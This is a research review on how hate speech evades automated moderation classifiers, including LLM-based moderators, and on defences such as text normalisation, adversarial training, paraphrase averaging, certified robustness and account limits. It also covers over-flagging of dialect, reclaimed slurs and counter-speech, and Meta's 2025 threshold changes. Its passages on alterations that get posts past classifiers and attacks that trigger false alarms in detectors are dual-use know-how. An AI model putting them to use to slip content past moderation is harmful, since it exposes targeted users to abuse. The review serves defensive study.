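A model's ability to detect hateful sentences could differ considerably from its ability to recover the original words. With code words, GPT-4o mini stopped recovering most of the original words well before it missed half of the sentences. With newly coined words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed more than half of the sentences once they contained four such words, but it could still recover most of the original words when there were five.

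Algospeak is useful because its intended readers have knowledge that the classifier lacks. The experiment leaves out this difference because it used the same models in both roles. The results therefore support the general shape of the trade-off, but they can't show how much disguise works best for any human audience, and the researchers call for tests with people.

### What platforms publish

Platforms have records that outside researchers lack, but most of the numbers they publish don't show how much hate speech their classifiers miss. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that a rise in removals could result from more hate speech, more moderation or a change in policy.

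The proactive rate is the share of content a platform acted on that it found before any user reported it. Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) puts this rate for hate speech at over 97%, up from 23.6% when the company began reporting it. The calculation leaves out posts that nobody found, so a platform can have a high proactive rate and still miss most hate speech. For example, if users publish 1,000 hateful posts and the platform removes 40, of which its own systems found 39, the proactive rate is 97.5% even though the platform missed 96% of the hateful posts.

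The example may be close to what happened. Facebook's own researchers estimated that the company acted on only about 3–5% of hate speech, according to internal documents described in Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram*. Facebook disputed this and pointed to its prevalence figures. The estimate is from the same period as the 97% rate and is too old to describe Meta's present systems.

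Prevalence is the share of all views that go to violating content. Meta measures it by having reviewers label a sample of what people saw, according to its *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020). The sample is weighted by views, so a post seen by a million people is a million times more likely to be included than a post seen by one. Because the sample is drawn from what people saw, it can include content that the classifiers missed, which counts if the reviewers recognise it as violating.

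In the third quarter of 2020, hate speech made up 0.10–0.11% of views on Facebook, and a year later Meta announced that the figure had fallen by almost half. For the second quarter of 2026, Meta reports notable changes since the end of 2025 in only two areas, nudity and sexual activity (0.07–0.08% prevalence on Facebook) and violent and graphic content (0.20–0.21%), which implies that the prevalence of hateful conduct stayed about the same.

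Such small shares are difficult to measure. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the problem at Pinterest, where violations are rare and human labels are expensive. If a random sample of 10,000 views contains ten hateful ones, the true prevalence could be from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Narrowing that range to 0.10–0.11% would take more than a million labelled views. Pinterest's team uses machine learning to help choose the sample and LLMs to label it.

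A small share can also amount to a large number of views. The Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* argues that Meta's metric makes the problem look small, and calculates that Facebook users see hate speech 500,000 to 600,000 times a year per 100,000 users, or five to six times each. For three billion users that would be 15 to 18 billion views a year, although the institute gives a total of 5.8 billion.

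The results also depend on who labels the sample. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to better reviewer training and workflows. If nothing else changed, reviewers had previously overlooked about a third of the violations. Coded hate is presumably easier to overlook than nudity. Meta also announced in the report that it would start using AI tools to measure prevalence. This could make larger samples affordable, but if the measurement and moderation tools miss the same disguised posts, the prevalence figures won't include those posts.

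Prevalence can stay flat while some people receive much more abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*). Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025 (The Star, 2026, *Watchdog*). Both could be true, because the group looked at abuse of American politicians, whereas Meta's figure averages over everything people see on the platform and uses Meta's own definition of hate.

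### Not recognised, disguised or left up

Even a perfectly accurate prevalence figure would not be a miss rate, because prevalence counts views of violating content whatever the reason people saw it. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) lists four reasons: the platform detects the content only after people have seen it, it is waiting for review, a reviewer makes a mistake, or nobody detects or reports it. A platform that removed every hateful post after an hour would eventually catch them all, but its prevalence would still be above zero because people would have seen some of the posts before removal.

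A hateful post can get past a classifier because the classifier doesn't recognise plain wording or because the author disguised it. The Twitch audit measured how often a classifier in daily use misses plain wording, but it used the researchers' test messages rather than users' posts. No comparable rate exists for disguised posts on live platforms. The collection behind *EvoHarmBench* contains thousands of disguised posts that escaped moderation until users reported them, but it doesn't show how many the platforms caught or how many nobody reported. AutoMod's failures on altered phrases show that a disguise can work on Twitch, but not how many people there use one.

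Other hateful posts stay up because the platform has chosen to leave them. Posts that its rules permit don't count towards prevalence. Posts that break the rules do count, even if the platform has stopped looking for that kind of content, and in the data they look the same as posts that the classifier missed. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content* describes Meta's move in January 2025 from proactive enforcement towards relying on user reports. Meta's figures since then probably include posts that it had stopped looking for, but their share is unknown.

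A platform could separate these causes with data it already collects. The reviewers who label the prevalence sample could record whether the author disguised each hateful post, and the platform could look up the post's classifier score and the threshold in force at the time. For hateful conduct, Meta publishes prevalence, the amount of content it acted on, the proactive rate, and the numbers of appeals and restored posts. None of these figures separates disguised posts from those the classifier simply failed to recognise.

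## Which defences reduce evasion, and by how much?

A platform can defend against evasion before a post reaches the classifier, in the classifier itself, or in the system around it. Some of the measured gains are large, but most come from tests in which nobody revised an altered post after the defence caught it. These tests show how well a defence handles known evasion techniques, not how well it withstands someone who keeps trying.

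### Cleaning up the text

Normalisation converts disguised text to a standard form before classification. The system in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which detects AI-written text, first replaces lookalike letters from other alphabets, then converts typographic quotes and dashes to plain ones, strips accents, deletes invisible characters and finally collapses extra spaces. It needs its own table of lookalikes because Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, treats a Cyrillic letter and its Latin lookalike as unrelated. The paper recommends cleaning posts when classifying them but leaving the training data alone, since cleaning that data would remove altered examples that the model could learn from.

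Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, measured the effect of normalisation on a Polish safety classifier with 124 million parameters. They altered 520 harmful prompts in six ways and ran the classifier with and without a cleaning program. The table gives the F1 score, averaged over five categories of harm, and the share of verdicts that differed from those on the unaltered prompts. F1 on the unaltered prompts was 0.496.

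| Alteration | F1, not cleaned | F1, cleaned | Verdicts changed, not cleaned | Verdicts changed, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike letters | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Digits and symbols for letters | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Added spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Accents removed | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Several at once | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
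| Average | 0.405 | 0.473 | 8.7% | 3.0% |

Cleaning the prompts recovered about three quarters of the lost F1 on average without retraining, but only about half when the prompts combined several alterations. The program did not restore missing accents, because removing an accent destroys information and had little effect on the classifier.

Górski and colleagues call their test a partly closed loop because they wrote both the alterations and the program that reverses them, and had already trained the classifier on three of the six alterations. They therefore make no claim about an adaptive attacker. All the prompts were harmful, so the test can't show whether the program makes harmless text look harmful.

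Cleaning can damage ordinary text. *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025) proposes splitting words at underscores, but acknowledges that this would also split text where the underscore was intentional. A spelling corrector may similarly damage names and slang.

More importantly, normalisation does not help against euphemisms, code words that are also everyday words, or well-written paraphrases, because they contain nothing to correct.

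### A logic layer around Perspective

To apply its rule for negation, *Not-in-Perspective* uses a grammar tagger to find the negated parts of a comment and has Perspective score each part separately. After reversing the scores of negated insults, the program averages the parts according to their length:

new score = Σ (words in the part ÷ words in the comment) × score of the part.

Perspective gave 0.80 to a comment saying that people who disagree about climate change are *not* idiots. The program reduced this to 0.11.

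In a larger test, the researchers inserted "not" before the offending words in toxic comments to produce 800 sentences. Perspective alone classified 0.3% of them as non-toxic, compared with 82–87% for the two best versions of the program. Another version, which replaced negated words with their antonyms, classified 37–42% as non-toxic, partly because many swear words have no antonym. It was also slow, because a comment with three negated words and five antonyms for each has 125 versions to score.

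These figures measure false positives, not evasion. The researchers counted every test sentence as non-toxic, so a program that approved everything would have scored 100%. They did not check whether their program still caught toxic comments. Some of the 800 sentences may have deserved their high scores, since the researchers acknowledge that other very toxic words remained in them.

The program could also make some evasion easier, because weighting by length brings back the dilution problem that Gröndahl and colleagues described. If a negation elsewhere in a 30-word comment separates a three-word insult scoring 0.95 from the other 27 words, which score 0.05, the whole comment scores only 0.14.

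### Training on altered text

In adversarial training, engineers add altered texts to the training data and label them with their true category. Lees and colleagues found that this fully restored the performance that Perspective's newer model had lost to a known kind of letter substitution. A classifier trained this way may still fail on alterations that were not in its training data.

*ContiGuard* (Kang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on comments altered in nine ways, including misspellings, abbreviations and distracting extra text. Nine existing detectors averaged between 55% and 65% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. Kang and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT on one kind of alteration at a time. Each resulting model did well on the kind it was trained on, but worse on almost all the others, and no better than chance on many of them.

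Their own method updates the classifier whenever a new kind of alteration appears. An LLM writes notes on what the altered text probably means, and the classifier uses these notes along with the text. The method also keeps a few examples of each earlier alteration in the training data so that the classifier stays accurate on them. After all nine updates, the classifier labelled 86.5% of the altered comments correctly.

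The comparison with the existing detectors favours the method, because those detectors had not been trained on the alterations. A BERT model trained on all nine kinds at once reached 85.9% accuracy, and one trained on them one after another, with no protection against forgetting, reached 78.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on labelled examples of each alteration. The LLM's notes also helped, since the method's accuracy fell to 82.0% without them.

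Updating the classifier was also quick, as training on about 500 examples of a new alteration took around nine minutes, and the classifier still performed well. On a real platform, noticing a new alteration and labelling enough examples of it would probably take much longer, and the alteration would keep working in the meantime.

People can also write the difficult examples. In *Learning from the Worst* (2020), Vidgen and colleagues trained a model on existing hate-speech datasets and asked annotators to write texts that would trick it. They then retrained the model on those texts and repeated the process, for four rounds in total. In the last two rounds, the annotators also worked on particular types of hate and took ideas from real hate sites. As the models became more accurate, the annotators had to write harder texts, and accuracy was lower on the test sets from later rounds.

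DynaHate comes closer to an adaptive test than automatically altered text does, because the people who wrote it responded to the model and knew what readers would understand. But it is now a fixed dataset, and the audit of Twitch used it as one, so it doesn't reflect later models or coded terms.

Adding more past cases is not enough by itself, as fine-tuning on 5,000 real posts made almost no difference in *EvoHarmBench*. Engineers can also make a classifier less robust without noticing if they choose models by the usual validation score. Górski and colleagues tried two routine changes to the training of their Polish classifier. Both raised F1 on familiar data slightly, from 0.911 to 0.914, but F1 on the unfamiliar harmful prompts fell from 0.70 to 0.66 with one change and to 0.61 with the other.

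### Averaging over models and paraphrases

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, so an evader has to fool most of them at once. How much harder that is depends on how different the models are. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 experiment in which rewrites that always fooled one type of network also fooled two other types 85% and 90% of the time. In *HateBench*, by contrast, at most half of the rewrites prepared on a surrogate model fooled the real classifier. Combining nearly identical models helps little. When Górski and colleagues combined two versions of their classifier, the pair did no better than the single model on three outside test sets and worse on a fourth.

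Chai and colleagues average over wordings as well as models. Their reasoning is that a successful rewrite exploits a lucky choice of words, which other wordings of the same message will not share. The system asks an LLM for *N* paraphrases of each incoming post, has the classifier score the post and all the paraphrases, and takes the average:

average score = (*p*₀ + *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ) / (*N* + 1).

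Suppose a disguised post scores 0.20 and its four paraphrases score 0.80, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.70. The average of all five scores is 0.67, which exceeds a threshold of 0.5, so the classifier catches the post even though the post's own score would not.

Chai and colleagues also derive a minimum probability that the verdict is right. If the scores of equivalent wordings have variance σ², and their mean lies a distance δ from the threshold, then

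P(right verdict) ≥ 1 − σ² / [(*N* + 1) δ²].

With σ and δ both 0.2, four paraphrases give the right verdict at least 80% of the time, and nine at least 90%. These figures hold only if the paraphrases' scores are independent and the classifier is right about the message on average. If their mean score is on the wrong side of the threshold, adding paraphrases makes a wrong verdict more likely. This could easily happen with implicit hate, which classifiers often miss even in plain wording.

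The main experiment used PHEME, a dataset of 6,425 tweets about news events, some of which spread rumours. Four existing programs altered the test tweets. The table gives the attack success rate, which in this study counts any verdict that became wrong.

| Defence | Character changes | Synonyms | LLM rephrasing | Mixed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BERT) | 57% | 58% | 44% | 75% |
| Adversarial training | 51% | 49% | 40% | 63% |
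| Averaging over random synonym swaps | 47% | 47% | 45% | 61% |
| Detecting and undoing alterations | 32% | 30% | 34% | 41% |
| One LLM rewrite before classification | 19% | 21% | 20% | 35% |
| Averaging over LLM paraphrases | 16% | 16% | 23% | 32% |
| The same, with five models | 12% | 15% | 15% | 20% |

Adversarial training helped only a little. Most of the improvement came from having an LLM reword the text, and a single rewording did nearly as well as averaging over several. Using five models lowered attackers' success rates further.

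A more elaborate version gives more weight to predictions that seem reliable and trains both the models and the weighting on altered texts. Chai and colleagues trained it on three kinds of alteration and tested it on a fourth. Attacks succeeded 13% of the time, compared with about 15% for the best rival method after they had strengthened it with similar components. With BERT alone instead of five models, the rate was 31%. On the alterations used in training, using BERT alone raised the rate only from 11% to 15%. Using a variety of models therefore seems to help most against kinds of alteration not used in training.

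How well these results transfer to hate speech is uncertain. Chai and colleagues included a hate-speech dataset, but with only 100 test texts, too few for precise rates. In *HateBench*, paraphrasing often removed the hate. If that happened here, the paraphrases would lower the average score of a post that the platform should flag. A code word that the LLM doesn't recognise could also survive in every paraphrase.

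The main results cover only altered text, so they don't show how many ordinary posts the defence would misclassify. The defence also adds a lot of computation. With nine paraphrases and five models, an LLM must write nine texts for each post, and the models must make 50 classifications. Chai and colleagues consider their system efficient enough for practical use, but a platform would probably reserve it for posts whose first score was near the threshold.

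### What a certificate guarantees

The success rates of the defences described so far depend on who is attacking. Certified robustness instead offers a mathematical guarantee. For a given text, it provides a radius *r*, and making up to *r* edits to that text cannot change the classifier's verdict. An edit here means inserting, deleting or substituting one token.

The usual method is randomised smoothing. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced a version based on deletion, and *CERT-ED* (2024) extended it to classifiers with more than two categories. The method makes many copies of a post and deletes each token from each copy with probability *p*. An ordinary classifier then labels the shortened copies, and the smoothed score μ is the share it flags.

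Suppose an evader substitutes *r* tokens. With probability *p*ʳ, the random deletion removes all of the substitutes, and what is left could just as well have come from the original post. Only the remaining copies can produce different labels, so

μ(altered post) ≥ μ(original post) − (1 − *p*ʳ).

The same limit covers insertions and deletions. For example, a post might score 0.99 on a system that flags anything scoring 0.5 or more. If the program deletes 90% of the tokens, up to six edits can't bring the score below the threshold, because 0.99 − (1 − 0.9⁶) = 0.52. The guarantee covers only one edit if the program deletes 60% of the tokens, and none if it deletes 50%.

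High deletion rates are a problem for short posts. If each word is one token, deleting 90% of a 20-word tweet leaves two words on average, and the classifier would have to recognise the hate in 99% of the shortened copies. *AdaptDel* (2025) adapts the deletion rate to the text to try to reduce this problem. The program estimates μ from a random sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

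A certificate covers every evader who stays within its radius, including one who knows exactly how the defence works and has unlimited attempts. Even a small radius could be useful, because the strongest synonym program in *HateBench* changed only about one word in nine, or roughly two in a 20-word post. But a misspelling that splits one token into three counts as three edits, and a paraphrase that replaces most of the words is far outside any realistic radius. Consistent with this limit, Chai and colleagues found that averaging over random synonym swaps, a related kind of smoothing, did nothing against LLM rephrasing.

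The guarantee also covers only whether a verdict stays the same, not whether it is correct. A hateful post that the classifier misses can have a certificate too, and adding "not" may reverse a post's meaning without changing its certified verdict. An operator can make violations harder to disguise by lowering the threshold on μ. In the example above, lowering it to 0.2 extends the radius from six edits to 14. *RS-Del* describes this as a trade-off between the categories, since a lower threshold also makes it easier for a permitted post to be flagged.

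### Looking for signs of alteration

A platform can try to detect altered text rather than resist it. A second program, called an attack detector, checks the posts that the classifier has passed and sends suspicious ones to a moderator. Rusert (2025) tested three such detectors in *RedHerring Attack*. One removes each word in turn and looks for unusual changes in the classifier's score. Another replaces rare words with common synonyms, on the assumption that an evasion program inserted the rare ones. The third adds a small disturbance to the input and checks whether the classifier's decision changes, because altered texts often lie close to the threshold.

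The detectors were right between 55% and 94% of the time, depending on the detector, classifier and dataset, on an even mix of original texts and texts that a program had altered using synonyms. The texts were news items and film reviews, not hate speech.

Rusert then tried to make the detectors less credible with a program that adds words to a text to trigger a false alarm, while the classifier's verdict stays correct. Repeated false alarms may lead moderators to ignore the detector or the platform to switch it off. Average detection accuracy fell by 20 to 71 points, depending on the detector and dataset. It fell most on texts of about 20 words, which are closest in length to many hateful posts.

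The detectors were right that the texts had been altered, but Rusert counts the alarms as errors because the alterations did not mislead the classifier. Three annotators mostly agreed with Rusert, though their agreement with one another was only fair. They agreed with the detector on 41% of these texts, compared with 67% of texts altered by the ordinary synonym program and 87% of unaltered texts.

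Retraining one of the detectors on the new attack raised its accuracy by only five to nine points, to at most 16%. Cancelling the detector's alarm whenever the classifier is very confident was simpler and worked much better, because an ordinary evasion program usually leaves the classifier unsure, whereas Rusert's program does not. On news items, this raised one detector's accuracy on the misleading texts from 34.9% to 82.6%. But the same detector then caught only 88.9% of the texts altered by ordinary evasion, down from 96.8%.

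An evader could also easily anticipate the remedy and keep rewriting a post until the classifier passed it with high confidence, at which point the check would cancel the detector's alarm. Rusert tested the remedy against ordinary evasion and against his own attack, but not against an evader who combined the two. However, his attack assumes that the evader can see confidence scores from both the classifier and the detector, which platforms rarely show.

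### Limits on attempts, feedback and accounts

Defences in the surrounding system can work even when the classifier is weak, because they either use evidence from outside the text or make it harder for adversaries to find a disguise that works.

Withholding the classifier's scores removes the signal that most evasion programs follow. The surrogate tests in *HateBench* give some idea of the effect, since success rates fell by about half or more when the evader lacked the real classifier's scores. Part of this drop occurred because the evader also couldn't correct rewrites that failed.

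A rate limit restricts how many attempts an attacker can make. It works best against word-by-word searches on long texts and much less well on short ones, as the 50-query tests by Przybyła and colleagues showed.

A platform can also look for runs of near-identical submissions. A program that needs hundreds of queries to disguise a post submits hundreds of versions of almost the same text. If the classifier has flagged most of them, the platform has good reason to distrust the version that passes, whatever its score. Text-comparison software can find these runs without detecting hate speech. It will also find petitions, song lyrics and jokes that thousands of people copy, so similarity alone is poor grounds for removal. This defence doesn't help against someone who prepares the post elsewhere and submits it once.

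Account limits change the odds in a way that is easy to calculate. Suppose each rewrite has an independent 10% chance of passing and the platform closes an account after three flagged posts. The probability that at least one rewrite gets through before the account closes is

1 − 0.9³ = 27%.

If each post has a 10% chance of evading the classifier and each account gets three attempts, someone with ten accounts has a 96% chance of getting at least one post through (1 − 0.9³⁰ = 0.96). A strike rule that stops most lone harassers therefore does little against a campaign unless the platform can link the accounts. Shared devices, payment details, creation dates and posting times can reveal these links, and rewording a post does not change them.

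Closing accounts can be a weak defence. In the Twitch audit, the researchers' bots sent an average of roughly 3,600 messages per account despite repeated bans, although no viewers were there to report them.

User reports can catch coded language that the classifier misses, because some users may understand it. Such reports exposed the disguised posts that *EvoHarmBench* is based on. But reports arrive only after someone has seen the post, and evaders can file false reports against the people they target.

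The experiments on score access and query limits were simulations. None tested account signals or similarity checks on a live platform, so they don't show how much evasion these controls prevent. Chai and colleagues acknowledge that technical measures in the classifier may not be enough and suggest also studying operational ones.

### Testing against an evader who knows the defence

A fixed test applies the same alterations whether or not they work, but an evader drops the ones that fail. For example, four kinds of alteration might each get 80% of texts past a classifier, and a defence might completely stop three of them. In a test that uses all four equally often, the success rate falls from 80% to 20%. An evader who notices what works uses only the fourth and still succeeds 80% of the time.

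Chai and colleagues partly allow for this by reporting the worst result among their four attack programs, which was a 20% success rate against their five-model system. But an evader can try all four programs on the same text and needs only one success. The four rates were 12%, 15%, 15% and 20%, so the combined rate could be anywhere from about 20%, if the same texts were vulnerable to every program, to 62%, if each program succeeded on different texts. Their second experiment is further from an adaptive test, because they ran every defence on the same set of altered tweets in each scenario and didn't adjust the tweets in response to each defence.

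In an adaptive test, the evader has to know the defence and use a search designed to beat it. Against normalisation, the evader would look for changes that the cleaning program doesn't reverse. Against paraphrase averaging, the evader would try to lower the average score instead of the score of a single text. Against an attack detector, the evader would try to get past the classifier and the detector at the same time.

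The test must also cover the whole system, including the cleaning program, the thresholds and any limits on accounts. Testers should state how many attempts the evader gets and what feedback they receive, and test the undefended system under the same conditions. Otherwise, a tight limit on attempts can be mistaken for a strong defence. Members of the intended audience should then check that the successful rewrites keep their original meaning. If the platform plans to retrain the classifier regularly, the evader should get to try again after each update, because a single round measures only how well the defence works at first.

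The test should also include harmless posts, classified at the same thresholds. When Górski and colleagues set their thresholds using only harmful prompts, F1 on those prompts was about 0.70, but the classifier flagged every harmless text as crime-related. Setting the thresholds on a balanced mix of harmful and harmless texts avoided this, but F1 on the harmful prompts fell to about 0.50.

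## What happens to lawful and harmless speech when a filter is made stricter?

A platform that is missing disguised hateful posts can lower its classifier's threshold to also flag posts with middling scores, which many disguised posts receive. Some of the extra posts it flags will be harmless. Because hateful posts are rare, even a small rise in the false-positive rate, the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags, can produce far more wrong flags than right ones.

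Suppose 1,000 of a million posts are hateful. The classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The platform then lowers the threshold, which raises recall to 95% and the false-positive rate to 3%.

| | Original threshold | Lower threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts caught | 900 | 950 | +50 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 9,990 | 29,970 | +19,980 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8% | 3% | −5 points |

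Each additional hateful post costs about 400 wrong flags.

The same classifier looks much better where hate is common. If π is the prevalence, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = π*r* / [π*r* + (1 − π)*f*].

At the original threshold, precision would be 91% if a tenth of all posts were hateful, and 99% on a research dataset in which half the texts are hateful. If only one post in 1,000 were hateful, a classifier with the same recall would have to wrongly flag no more than about 90 of the 999,000 harmless posts in every million to reach 91%. Meta reports similar precision for its removals, but its figure covers every kind of violation and includes decisions by human reviewers, so it is weak evidence of how precise the hate-speech classifier is on its own.

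Even a low error rate can produce many mistaken removals on a large platform. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta mistakenly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of the hundreds of billions of items that people posted. A rate just below one in 1,000 would mean almost 100 million mistaken removals for every 100 billion items.

### Whose posts look hateful

Filters most often wrongly flag writing that resembles hate speech on the surface. This includes slurs that members of a group have reclaimed, counter-speech that quotes abuse to answer it, ordinary posts in some dialects, and educational posts, which AutoMod often blocked in the Twitch audit.

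The best-known evidence on dialect comes from Sap and colleagues, who found in 2019 that widely used hate-speech datasets associated features of African American English with toxicity (recounted in Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*). Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or if the person who wrote it identified as African American. When Sap and colleagues told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators became less likely to call it offensive. Part of the bias therefore came from the labels, and collecting more labels in the same way would not remove it.

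LLM moderators also have trouble with reclaimed slurs. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language-model systems and Perspective on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs aimed at Black people, gay men or women. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each post's use of the slur was reclaimed or derogatory. The systems' agreement with the majority judgment, measured by Cohen's κ (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. For the slur against Black people, nearly all the systems scored below zero.

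A system that labeled every post "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time, because that was the share of reclaimed uses. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service did better, and only with a prompt that defined reclaimed use. The test put the models at a disadvantage because annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, which a moderator often can't know. The models were also much weaker than the best ones available in 2026.

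Counter-speech is difficult to classify for a similar reason. It often repeats the words it objects to. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers on replies that experts had written to hateful statements. Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20% of the replies as hateful, and GPT-4 flagged 9%. On a larger set that also included replies to misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of the replies in which it had mistaken a quoted phrase for the author's own view, and 5% of the rest. Prompts that explained the difference between quoting a view and expressing it reduced the errors.

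Newer models can still flag a lot of harmless speech. Qwen3Guard, released in 2025, is a family of LLMs trained to detect unsafe text. Sabadin and colleagues found that its smallest version flagged about 65% of counter-speech and 52% of reclaimed slurs in tests from the HateCheck family. Its developers built it to screen chatbot requests under a broad safety policy, so a model with a hate-speech policy might do better.

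Recent evidence on dialect is less direct because it comes from models built for other tasks. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), the best emotion-detection models falsely detected anger and disgust more often in African American English texts. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models, which score answers during LLM training, were about 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences for texts in African American English than for texts in mainstream English. An LLM moderator could have either weakness, but neither study tested LLM moderators.

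### Defences that can add to the mistakes

Adversarial training can make a classifier more likely to flag harmless text that has unusual spelling. If engineers add only hateful texts with altered spelling to the training data, unusual spelling will correlate with hate in that data, and the classifier may treat the spelling itself as evidence of hate. People who write in dialect, are learning the language or misspell words for fun would then have more harmless texts flagged. Adding harmless texts with the same alterations should weaken the correlation.

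The measured side effects are small on average. *TaeBench* (2024) trained two classifiers on toxic comments that programs had altered to evade detection. The miss rate on altered comments fell from 75% to 15% for one classifier and from 54% to 23% for the other, while F1 and a related measure changed by less than 2% on ordinary comments.

The average false-positive rate can hide a large change for a small group. Suppose that 5% of a million posts are in a particular dialect and that the false-positive rate for those posts doubles from 2% to 4%. The overall rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points, but speakers of that dialect receive 1,000 more wrong flags.

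Classifiers can also become stricter by relying more on identity words. A simple word list tested by Sabadin and colleagues caught implicit hate largely because the texts named a group, and the same words caused many of its false positives. The table shows the effects of enlarging the list and of moving from a small Qwen3Guard model to a larger one. The harmless texts resembled hate on the surface, like the counter-speech described above.

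| Change | Harmless texts flagged | Implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| Very common words added to the English list | 52.7% → 70.2% | 60.7% → 45.7% |
| Larger Qwen3Guard model, English | 41.3% → 26.2% | 15.0% → 8.6% |
| Larger Qwen3Guard model, Arabic | 43.4% → 28.7% | 49.7% → 63.4% |

When the small model was made stricter by also counting texts it labelled "controversial", the share of harmless texts flagged rose from 40–50% to 78–85% in ten of the 11 languages. The stricter setting missed less hate only by flagging more harmless speech. In English, the larger model made fewer errors of both kinds, so a better classifier can catch more hate without flagging more harmless speech. In Arabic, the larger model was hardly better at telling hateful texts from harmless ones and mostly just flagged fewer texts. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds safety systems, but they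 tested only other organisations' open systems.

Rewriting the policy can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another, without making the model much better at telling harmful uses from harmless ones. Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma, Google's safety model, that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but the risk of missing real abuse also increased. They conclude that the model did not learn to distinguish the two uses, although the larger fall for reclaimed posts may reflect a slight improvement.

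### Meta raises its thresholds

In January 2025, Meta decided to accept more missed violations in return for fewer mistaken removals. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that automated filters would focus on illegal content and severe violations. For less severe violations, Meta would generally wait for a user to report the post, and would require much higher confidence from its filters before removing anything. Zuckerberg argued that the filters took down too much permitted content, but acknowledged that the change meant "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

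According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that 10–20% of these actions may have been mistakes, not counting its measures against large spam attacks. It then switched off the automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several reviews before a removal. By the end of March 2025, it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States.

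Meta's removals of hateful posts also fell, from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025, according to eMarketer's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). SMEX, a digital-rights group based in Lebanon, therefore attributes the drop in mistakes to Meta looking for fewer violations. This is a fair objection to a count of mistakes, since a platform that cancelled half its removals at random would also halve its mistakes.

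Random cancellations would leave precision unchanged, so the objection doesn't apply to it. Meta's first global precision figures, for the third quarter of 2025, were above 90% for Facebook and above 87% for Instagram, and Instagram later passed 90% too. These are higher than the 80–90% implied by the December 2024 estimate, though the estimates may not cover the same kinds of removal. Meta also reports that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025.

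A rough calculation shows how many correct removals a platform might give up to avoid mistakes. If we assume that 15% of Meta's hateful-conduct removals were wrong in early 2024 and 7.5% were wrong a year later, the company made about 860,000 fewer mistaken removals in the later quarter and 3.1 million fewer correct ones. Meta also narrowed its hate-speech rules in January 2025, so some of the 3.1 million posts would no longer have been violations.

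The prevalence figures changed less. In the first quarter of 2025, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, partly because of the work to reduce mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the same reason for another increase in violent content.

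Groups that track hate speech expected much worse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that the change could add 277 million harmful posts a year, according to NYU's *277 million more harmful posts could flood Facebook and Instagram, study says*. For the group's later study of comments aimed at members of Congress, the totals in Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026) make it possible to calculate shares as well:

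| Kind of comment | Six months before | Six months after | Share of all comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 0.31% → 0.54% |
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 0.08% → 0.14% |
| Harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 0.71% → 0.71% |

Total comments rose from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, in part because Meta had started recommending more political content. The share of comments that were hateful rose by about 70%, while the share that were harassment stayed the same. But for the politicians who received them, the fourfold rise in the number of hateful comments may matter more than their share of the total.

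The study can't separate the effect of weaker moderation from that of more political recommendations or a change of government. LLMs labelled the comments with about 79% accuracy, and errors can distort counts of such rare categories. But the data gives little sign that user reports made up for the drop in automated removals. According to Ynet, automated removals of harmful content fell from 35 million to 17.2 million between the two periods, while user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million.

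### Which error is worse?

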